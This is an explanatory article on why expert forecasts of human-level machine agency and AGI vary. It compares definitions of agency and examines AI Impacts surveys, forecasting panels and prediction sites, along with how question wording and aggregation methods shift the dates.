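# When will machines have human-level agency? Expert estimates and why they are hard to give

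## What would it mean for a machine to have agency comparable to a human's?

People who interview AI researchers often ask how many years remain until machines have agency comparable to a human's. Agency here is the capacity to form or adopt goals, act on them over time and adjust when circumstances change. Interest in the question grew once companies began to sell AI agents, which are software systems that use tools to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. They are usually built on a language model. Published forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, which researchers call timelines, range from a year or two to some time in the next century.

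Part of that spread arises because nobody has settled what would count as human-level agency. When people in the 1980s asked how long it would be before a computer beat the world chess champion, everyone knew what would count, and it happened in 1997. A researcher who answers "five years" about agency may be thinking of software that pursues goals competently, software that can do nearly any mental work a person can do, or a machine with its own goals rather than goals it was given. A system can easily have one of these traits without another. A chess program pursues a goal but can do nothing else, while a chatbot can answer questions on every subject but pursues nothing for longer than one reply. Some biologists hold that a bacterium has goals of its own, though it has no general ability.

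### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The most permissive account of having a goal comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed it from the early 1970s and set it out at book length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett describes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can work from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set hour without knowing its mechanism. The observer can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to do whatever would serve those wants. He argues that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further inner fact to look for.

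On Dennett's account, a thermostat barely counts as having goals, because saying it "wants" 20 degrees adds nothing to a description of its design. A chess computer clearly counts, because no opponent could anticipate its moves by thinking about its circuits, but anyone can reason that it will protect its queen. By this standard, machines have had goals for decades, and the open question is how many goals they have and how complicated those goals are.

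Computer scientists have mostly worked with a similar idea. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from the field. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that an observer can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Under their own stricter definition, AI agents perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across several domains, with limited external control. They add that none of this requires mental states like a human's. For example, a robot can cross a room and do complicated things there without humanlike beliefs about the room.

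### Goals of its own

Many people find all this too permissive. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three stricter conditions in "Defining Agency" (2009). An agent must be an individual, meaning that its own activity, not an observer's choice, sets the boundary between it and its surroundings. It must be a source of action, regulating its exchanges with the environment instead of merely undergoing them. And what it does must be able to succeed or fail by a norm that belongs to the system itself. A bacterium that swims away from sugar fails by such a norm because it will starve, whereas a thermostat that lets the room go cold fails only by the standard of the people who use it.

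Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, builds on this tradition and concludes that algorithms are not and will not become agents. Jaeger argues that general intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals. Organisms can do this because they are autopoietic, meaning they continually make and maintain their own parts. A cell, for example, makes its proteins, folds them and keeps up the chemical conditions in which they work. On this account, staying alive is a goal that nobody gave organisms, and other goals grow out of it. An algorithm makes none of its own parts. People supply its instructions, data, objective and computing environment, so Jaeger concludes that it always acts on someone's behalf. In Jaeger's view, training a model on broad data with no explicit task hides this dependence but doesn't remove it.

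The standard reply comes from functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind associated with Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. It holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. To want something is to be in a state that directs planning, persists through obstacles, responds to new information and gives way when something matters more. On this view, a computer with such a state wants something, whether or not it builds its own parts. Functionalists can also argue that a goal can be one's own even if it came from elsewhere. Evolution and upbringing gave humans their goals, and a pianist whose parents pushed her to the keyboard at four may still own her ambition at thirty, plausibly because she can examine it and could give it up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note similar theories, from Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor, that distinguish a dog eating because it is hungry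 from a person who wonders why she eats under stress and adopts a policy about it.

Jaeger has an answer to the point about origins, because his claim concerns what a system is doing now (keeping itself in existence) as well as where its goals came from. But his answer makes it harder to give a date, because agency in his sense is separate from the capabilities that AI companies are trying to improve. Every bacterium passes his test and no language model does, and a machine could be highly advanced in those capabilities while still lacking this kind of agency.

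This is why a person can say "never" without disputing any forecast about capability. Two researchers might agree that by 2032 software will write all new programs, run laboratories and manage companies. One, a functionalist, gives 2032 as the date for human-like agency. The other accepts the biological account and says it will never come. No observation would settle their disagreement, because they expect to observe the same things. Jaeger's position differs somewhat from the second researcher's because he also makes claims about performance. He grants that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks, but holds that they cannot handle ambiguous or ill-defined problems or create new ways of representing what they know. Evidence could count against these claims without affecting the argument about self-manufacture.

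Surveys do not always show which experts think a milestone is impossible in principle. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a capability milestone, with a "never" option for each (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of 170 respondents, 28 chose "never" at 90% and only 2 at 10%. Someone who names a year for 10% but chooses "never" for 90% doubts that the milestone will arrive but does not think it impossible in principle. At most, the two who chose "never" at 10% could have held that view. However, the question was about doing jobs, and one about agency might have revealed more people who hold it.

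### The definitions forecasters use

Forecasters mostly avoid the philosophical question by asking what work a machine can do. Müller and Bostrom wanted a term free of associations, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most" was also vague, since it could mean most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

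Later surveys kept the initials HLMI but changed the definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, takes the H to mean "human" and requires that machines collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the largest of the surveys run by the research group AI Impacts, sets the most demanding definition. Its HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This replaces "most" with "every" and adds the requirement that machines be cheaper. From here on, HLMI means this version unless otherwise noted.

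The same survey asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it should not matter whether employers actually buy the machines. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, yet respondents placed it decades later. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents considered adoption despite the instruction. This is plausible, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey told people to ignore.

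Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. It roughly means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which includes autonomy but leaves out abilities with no economic value. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions from forecasting and industry, ranging from a fixed level of cognitive skill to AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Only one of the eight, which they call autonomous goal-pursuit, is specifically about agency. It describes a system that formulates and pursues complex goals without a human specifying the methods. Their own working definition uses measurable task performance instead. Unless otherwise stated, a forecast date for AGI is therefore best read as an estimate of when machines will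 be able to do the work, not when they will have goals.

The automated coder is the narrowest of the common milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, describes it as the full automation of coding. A more concrete test is whether the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An AI could pass this test without being able to perform surgery or sell products, and without having goals of its own. Forecasters are interested in the milestone because software that can replace an AI company's programmers might speed up the development of better AI.

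For all of these, it can also be unclear which moment a forecast refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it starts to visibly affect society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

### Grading agency

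If agency comes in degrees, a scale might work better than a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose four scales, each from 0 to 5.

Autonomy rises from a system that acts only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, through one that does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions (level 3), to one that does everything without oversight. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with what sort of environment it is: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where effects pass through human hands. A weak agent in the physical world scores the same 3 as a moderately powerful one that acts through people. Goal complexity starts with one goal that the agent pursues directly. At level 4 the agent breaks a goal into many subgoals and has to balance and sequence them, and at level 5 it also interprets vague objectives and generates goal structures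 of its own. Generality goes from one skill to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. They worked through four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

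Although these systems are now old, the table still shows that machines can't be ranked on a single scale of agency. The car scores higher than the language model on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so "comparable to a human" would need a cut-off in every column. The top grade of goal complexity is also awkward for forecasting because it combines the ability to interpret a vague instruction, which users can check every day, with the ability to generate one's own goals, which the philosophers are arguing about.

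In *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues leave autonomy out of the definition of AGI. They grade capability by breadth and by performance relative to skilled adults. "Competent AGI", the level they think fits most existing definitions, means at least median performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not require human-like thinking or consciousness. A separate autonomy scale, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent, describes how people choose to use a system. Greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses but does not determine which one people choose, so a company might build an AGI and never let it act alone.

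*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) further separates autonomy from capability by treating autonomy as a design decision. Developers can make a capable agent stop regularly for a user's feedback, or let a less capable one run by itself on simple, well-defined jobs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, shows that most evaluations of autonomy, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, still rely on tests of capability.

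Research determines when a machine *could* work for a month without supervision. The date when machines *will* do so also depends on the decisions of managers, insurers and legislators, and an expert on neural networks has no special insight into those.

### One agent, many verdicts

In 2026, an engineer might give a coding agent access to a company's code and a written request for a feature that would take a skilled programmer a full working day to build. The agent would make a plan, edit files, run the tests, drop an approach that fails, try another and submit working code for the engineer to review the next morning. This use of an agent is fairly ordinary. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's own report that, as of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged.

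| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour (Dennett) | Meets it | Assuming that it "wants" the tests to pass predicts what it does next |
| Goal complexity, level 4 | Meets it | It splits the job into subgoals, orders them and revises the order |
| HLMI, FAOL | Fails | Software cannot wire a house or perform surgery |
| Competent AGI | One task cannot show it | The standard covers most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones |
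| Automated coder | Not tested | No company has tried working without its human engineers |
| Goals of its own, biological account | Fails | The agent does not produce or maintain itself |
| Goals of its own, functionalist account | Not tested | The engineer chose the goal |

The row on the automated coder is easy to misjudge, because a company where AI writes nine-tenths of the code may still depend on people to decide what to build and to catch the errors that matter, or it may hardly need them. Giving an agent a longer task wouldn't help with the last row either. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out that time horizons, which measure how long a task AI agents can complete, capture how much a system accomplishes once somebody has told it to act. An agent that finished a year-long project on request would be enormously capable, but it might still never take up a project unasked.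 A test of that would have to give the agent free time and no instructions, and people would then argue about whether its training had supplied the instructions in advance.

### Years, odds and evidence

Even when the event is clearly defined, the question "how many years?" calls for a single number, but a forecaster's opinion is a spread of probabilities. In late 2026, for example, a forecaster might give the automated coder a 4% chance of arriving in 2027, 8% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030, 7% in 2031 and 5% in each of 2032 and 2033, with 40% on later years and 10% on never.

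Her modal date, the single most likely year, is 2029. Her median date, by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2033, because her percentages up to then add up to 50. She could therefore honestly tell an interviewer either "three years" or "seven years". Although 2029 is her most likely year, she gives only a 24% chance that the event will have happened by the end of it. Stating the probability that the event will have happened by a given year avoids this confusion, and doing so for several years describes most of her opinion.

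The mean is a poor guide to these forecasts because very distant dates can raise it a lot, and no forecast can be earlier than the present to offset them. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081, even with "never" answers excluded. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Such a curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it can represent a firm "never" only as a very distant date.

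Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them will happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues point out that there are none for AGI. A good record of forecasting elections or next year's test scores is some evidence of skill, but that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

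Checking a forecast also requires resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for what evidence will settle it. "Human-level agency by 2031" has no such rules. "By 31 December 2031, an AI system given only a one-page request completes at least half of fifty unpublished software projects, each of which took a professional a month, with independent engineers judging the results" comes close to having them, but it defines agency more narrowly. Prediction platforms must write such rules, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes their forecasts earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions, since a narrower definition is easier to meet.

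## What do surveys and forecasting panels say, and how much does the wording matter?

The experts whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence. When AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, the answer was 2061. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that can do most professions, while AI Impacts asked different people about machines that can do every task, so the gap doesn't show that experts became two decades more pessimistic in three years. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median was 2040. The median was 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers.

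More recent estimates also differ partly because of who answered and what they were asked. In the AI Impacts surveys, we can measure the effect of wording because the team randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. In 2016, the combined forecast of 352 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. *2022 AI expert survey results*, the first announcement of the next round, put that date at 2059, though AI Impacts later reported it as 2060. In the October 2023 round, the date fell to 2047. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that the date in that round was 2042.

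An expert who thinks progress is exactly on schedule will give the same date in every survey, so the number of years remaining will shrink even though the forecast hasn't changed. This is roughly what happened between 2016 and 2022, when the date moved by only a year or two and the years remaining fell from 45 to 37. The date then moved twelve or thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier over the next fourteen months. At the end of 2024, it was 18 years away.

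The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys, is the obvious explanation for the big jump, but a change in whom AI Impacts invited could account for part of it. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 surveys both went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four more venues. The 2024 survey drew on the same six, so new venues can't explain the further drop that year.

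For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 92% of the authors it wanted to survey, 20,066 in all. It offered everyone $50 after comparing response rates with and without payment in a small pilot. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2024 survey had a lower response rate of about 10%. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

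Response rates this low could distort the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A critic raised this objection in a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and a defender replied that it did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. AI Impacts could partly check this by comparing respondents by seniority. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, but seniority made little difference to whether respondents thought HLMI would turn out extremely badly. This suggests that the lower participation of senior researchers did not much distort the results on risk, but they might still have given different dates.

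The survey probably also has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran it think so too, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their employees' opinions would be useful because they see systems before anyone else does, but they also have money and careers invested in fast progress. Including more of them would probably bring the date forward, but it might not make the date more accurate. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of this kind may already over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which may bias the date in the same direction, though nobody has measured the net effect.

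The 2042 figure also comes from answers that were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so it reflects what researchers had seen by the end of 2024. Another limitation, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge about the 2023 survey, is that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting.

### Every task or every occupation

In the December 2024 answers, full automation of labour (FAOL) reaches a 50% chance in 2098, 56 years after HLMI. Taken literally, this would mean that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but for another two generations there is some occupation that no machine could be built to do. The 2023 results had the same problem. In *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected humanity to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations", even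 with AI doing the AI research.

Quite possibly no respondent believes this, because AI Impacts asks some people about HLMI and others about FAOL, so nobody has to reconcile the two answers. People are assigned to the groups at random, so the FAOL group is unlikely to have more cautious people by chance. The gap must come mostly from the questions, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain it.

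People asked about occupations may have been thinking about adoption. Grace and colleagues raised this as one of several possible explanations for the gap in the 2023 results, but they don't know what caused it. Mowshowitz considers a version in which respondents expect humans to bar AI from some jobs. If so, 2098 is partly a forecast about law and custom, and we should not read it as a date for a capability.

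Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out two less obvious differences. People in the FAOL group estimate dates for a series of specific occupations before estimating one for all occupations. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may well be more cautious than someone who reads the phrase "every task" without that preparation. The HLMI question also includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", which the FAOL question does not. A respondent who fears a world war or a lasting ban on AI research should therefore give a later date for FAOL.

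A rough calculation shows that disruption can't explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In the 2023 data, the HLMI curve reaches 80% in about 2110, close to the year when the FAOL curve reaches 50%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to see a nearly 40% chance that something stops AI research for the rest of the century, which seems too high for a typical respondent. The other explanations are harder to test because the two questions differ in all these ways at once. A future survey could change one element at a time.

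The gap shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, as researchers brought both dates forward in roughly the same proportion. The wait for FAOL is still about four times as long as the wait for HLMI (142 years against 38 in 2022, 93 against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024), so the effect of the wording has stayed about as large as it was. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent to the 2016 survey thought it would take 100 years for FAOL to reach a 50% chance. By 2023, the median answer to that question had fallen to 70 years.

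Secondary accounts sometimes add to the confusion. Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap but use Müller and Bostrom's older definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. That definition would make the gap look easy to explain, because machines should be able to do most professions well before they can do all of them. The gap is puzzling because AI Impacts asked about all tasks and all occupations.

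### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varies what respondents have to supply. Half of them see a probability and give a number of years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). The other half see a number of years and give a probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both. Adamczewski's tables of the raw 2023 answers show that the two groups differed a great deal:

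| Event | Median answer when people name a year | Median answer when people name a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% in 20 years | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

Researchers who were asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2043, 20 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put the 50% date at about 2063. Changing the event as well makes the range much wider. Researchers who gave probabilities for FAOL saw only a 10% chance of it within 50 years. All the respondents came from the same pool and answered in the same fortnight.

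The effect also appears for narrower questions. Researchers asked for the probability that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Adamczewski notes that asking for probabilities systematically produces later dates in these surveys.

Why this happens is less clear. Part of the reason may be that the probability format lets people dismiss the event by entering 0%, which was the median answer for FAOL within ten years. Someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% must give a year, even if she doubts that the event will ever happen. Respondents might also take the years in the question as a hint about what range is reasonable. We can't tell from either explanation which format gets closer to what people think, or whether most of them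 had an opinion before the survey.

Some questions in the survey are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This could mean that opinions on extinction are more stable than opinions on dates, or that 5% is what many people write when they think something is unlikely but not negligible.

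### From thousands of answers to one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 survey's headline date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers. It then averaged the probabilities on all the curves for each year, combining both question formats, and took the year when this average reached 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents. Ana expects the event soon and gives 3, 10 and 23 years for her 10%, 50% and 90% points. Ben gives 10, 30 and 70 years, and Carol gives 50, 150 and 350. A gamma distribution, the type of curve that AI Impacts uses, fits all three sets of answers closely, and the fitted curves produce these probabilities:

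| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carol | Mean of the three | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72% | 21% | 1% | 31% | 21% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 54 | 100% | 80% | 12% | 64% | 80% |
| 125 | 100% | 99% | 41% | 80% | 99% |

The mean reaches 50% after 30 years, so the headline would be "30 years". Only Ben agrees with that estimate. Ana is almost certain that the event will have happened by then, and Carol is almost certain that it won't have.

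Taking the median of the three probabilities in each year also gives 30 years, but the rest of the curve changes. The mean reaches 20% after about 10 years and 80% after 125, whereas the median reaches 20% after 15 and 80% after 54. Ana's confidence raises the mean in the early years, and Carol's doubts lower it in the late ones. The median matches Ben's forecast in every year, so it looks more certain.

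If Carol multiplies all her time estimates by ten, the 50% date from the mean barely moves, from 30 years to about 32, but the 80% date goes from 125 years to about 1,230. Ana and Ben are both near 100% by then, so the average can't reach 80% until Carol reaches 40%. The median doesn't change. Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on whether Carol has good reasons for her longer estimates or picked a large number without much thought.

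A third method would be to average the years instead of the probabilities. Ana's, Ben's and Carol's original 50% dates average 63 years, but Carol's revised answer raises the average to 513. In the real data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years and the median was 70, which is why nobody uses this method.

Adamczewski reran the analysis of the 2023 data to see which of these choices matter, starting with the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot always pass through three points, and sometimes it misses badly. One person gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He replaced the gamma with a more flexible curve that always passes through all three points. This matches people's answers more closely, but it hardly changed the combined forecast because most of the original fits were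 acceptable.

Other changes had much larger effects. He used the median of the probabilities instead of the mean, and he pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two descriptions of the same event. The dates on which the chance reaches 20%, 50% and 80% then come out as follows:

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
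| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(AI Impacts published 2116, not 2110, as the 50% date for FAOL.) The 2843 in the table is Carol's effect on a large scale. A minority of respondents think FAOL will take many centuries, which keeps the average below 80% until then. Pooling the two groups and taking the mean would give an 80% date between 2110 and 2843. The pooled date in the table can be earlier than both, at 2103, because it uses the median.

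Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. The geometric mean of odds, a well-known alternative, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If they answer 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. He couldn't use this method because so many respondents gave answers at or near 0% or 100% for any given year, and one such answer pulls the whole result to the same extreme.

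Adamczewski is moderately confident about pooling the two questions, partly because of how people use the results. He looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both, so readers usually saw only the earlier date. That is a good reason to report both dates, but a weaker one for replacing them with the pooled date of 2073. If some people in the FAOL group were thinking about adoption, pooling mixes forecasts of two different things, and the result depends on the equal weights he chose.

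A single date also hides how much respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. For FAOL in 2080 or 2100, most answers cluster near 0% or near 100%. The published charts can make respondents seem to agree more than they do, because the narrow band around the AI Impacts curve shows only how precisely the survey measures the average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski adds that because answers depend so heavily on the question's format, a purist might say that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

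### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts new questions to the same panel of experts in successive waves, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the wave of April and May 2026. The report defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation except those that are mainly physical.

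The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People can easily leave out that assumption when they repeat the figures. A forecaster who holds both of the experts' median views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only by some later year.

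This makes the panel's forecast hard to compare with the AI Impacts survey. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so in most respects it should be harder to reach than the panel's AGI. Yet its 50% date is 2042, eight years earlier than the experts' 2050, even though the AI Impacts respondents answered sixteen months before the panel did. Since the difference in wording would make the HLMI date later, the gap more likely comes from who was asked, how their answers were combined, and the panel's condition that most of its members must agree, which could add years if experts are slow to accept that AGI has arrived.

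The same wave also asked about something much easier to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected agents to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. So the typical expert expects about twenty years to pass between an AI that can reliably do a day's programming and one that beats top professionals at all desk work. People who give much earlier dates for AGI often agree with the panel about the programming but expect a shorter interval.

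The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task agents would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and gave a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours for all three groups. But METR added a preview of a new Anthropic model, Mythos, on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so people who answered late could have had information that earlier respondents lacked.

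An earlier LEAP question shows how hard it is to report this kind of result. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, cures cancers and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader who checked the full report objected that the summary had significantly misreported the answers. The scenario also combines several achievements, so someone who expects AI to outcompete software engineers by 2030 but not to write prize-worthy novels has no obvious way to answer.

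### Definitions with a test attached

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, defines its AI milestones with specific tests. Its question about the first "general AI system" requires one system to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on exam questions across many subjects, and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews. Its question about "weakly general" AI omits the robotics task and requires an easier conversation test, a language-comprehension test, a good score on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and skill at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

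These rules make it much clearer what would settle the forecast, but none of the tests requires a system to pursue a goal for weeks and adjust as circumstances change. A system could pass all of them and still be unable to run a project. The question could also resolve long after a system becomes capable of passing, because somebody has to put one system through every test and publish the results. A Metaculus date is a forecast for those particular tests, so a different date for HLMI does not show that the forecasters disagree.

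A small survey by the news site Cybernews is at the opposite extreme. It put a loosely defined question to 103 researchers online in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, the survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. AGI already exists according to 22.3% of respondents, while 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The median respondent therefore expected it between about 2029 and 2031.

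That is more than a decade earlier than the AI Impacts date. Some of the difference may be because experts have changed their minds since 2024, but "a wide range" of tasks is a far lower bar than "every task", and 103 people are too few to tell us much about the field. Oddly, just over half of the respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already exists or will exist within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% hold both views.

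### The dates side by side

Only table rows with the same event and similar respondents can show a change of opinion over time. The four HLMI rows come closest to meeting that condition.

| Source | Event | Respondents | Asked | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 170 experts | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 352 researchers | 2016 | 2061 |
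| AI Impacts | HLMI | 738 researchers | June–August 2022 | 2059 or 2060 |
| AI Impacts | HLMI | 1,714 answers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 774 answers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Adamczewski | HLMI and FAOL pooled | The same 2023 answers | October 2023 | 2073 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | HLMI | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | December 2024 | 2042 |
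| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | FAOL | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers | October 2026 | About 2029–2031 |

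## What do experts say when an interviewer asks for a number of years?

Experts tend to give less definite answers in interviews than in surveys, where most respondents enter a year. In 2018, GoodAI and SingularityNET, two companies trying to build human-level AI, polled people at a conference in Prague about when it would arrive. Of those who replied, 37% said within ten years, another 28% said twenty years, and only 2% said never. When a journalist asked experts individually, almost everyone who had an opinion surrounded it with caveats and "maybes", Robitzski reports in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*.

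### How experts avoid naming a year

The mildest hedge is a range. In January 2025, Kantrowitz asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's main AI laboratory, how far away AGI was (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). Hassabis answered, "Probably three to five years away," without saying how confident he was in that range. If he was 80% sure and thought AGI was as likely to arrive before the range as after it, he was giving it a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 90% chance within five. If he was only 50% sure, those chances were 25% and 75%.

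At a conference in Prague, the organisers asked for dates, mostly for fun. Kenneth Stanley, then a researcher at Uber, said "between 20 and 2,000 years". Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, chose 8 December 2026 because it would be his sixtieth birthday. Even Stanley's wide range, taken literally, rules out human-level AI before 2038, whereas more than a third of the people polled at the conference expected it by 2028.

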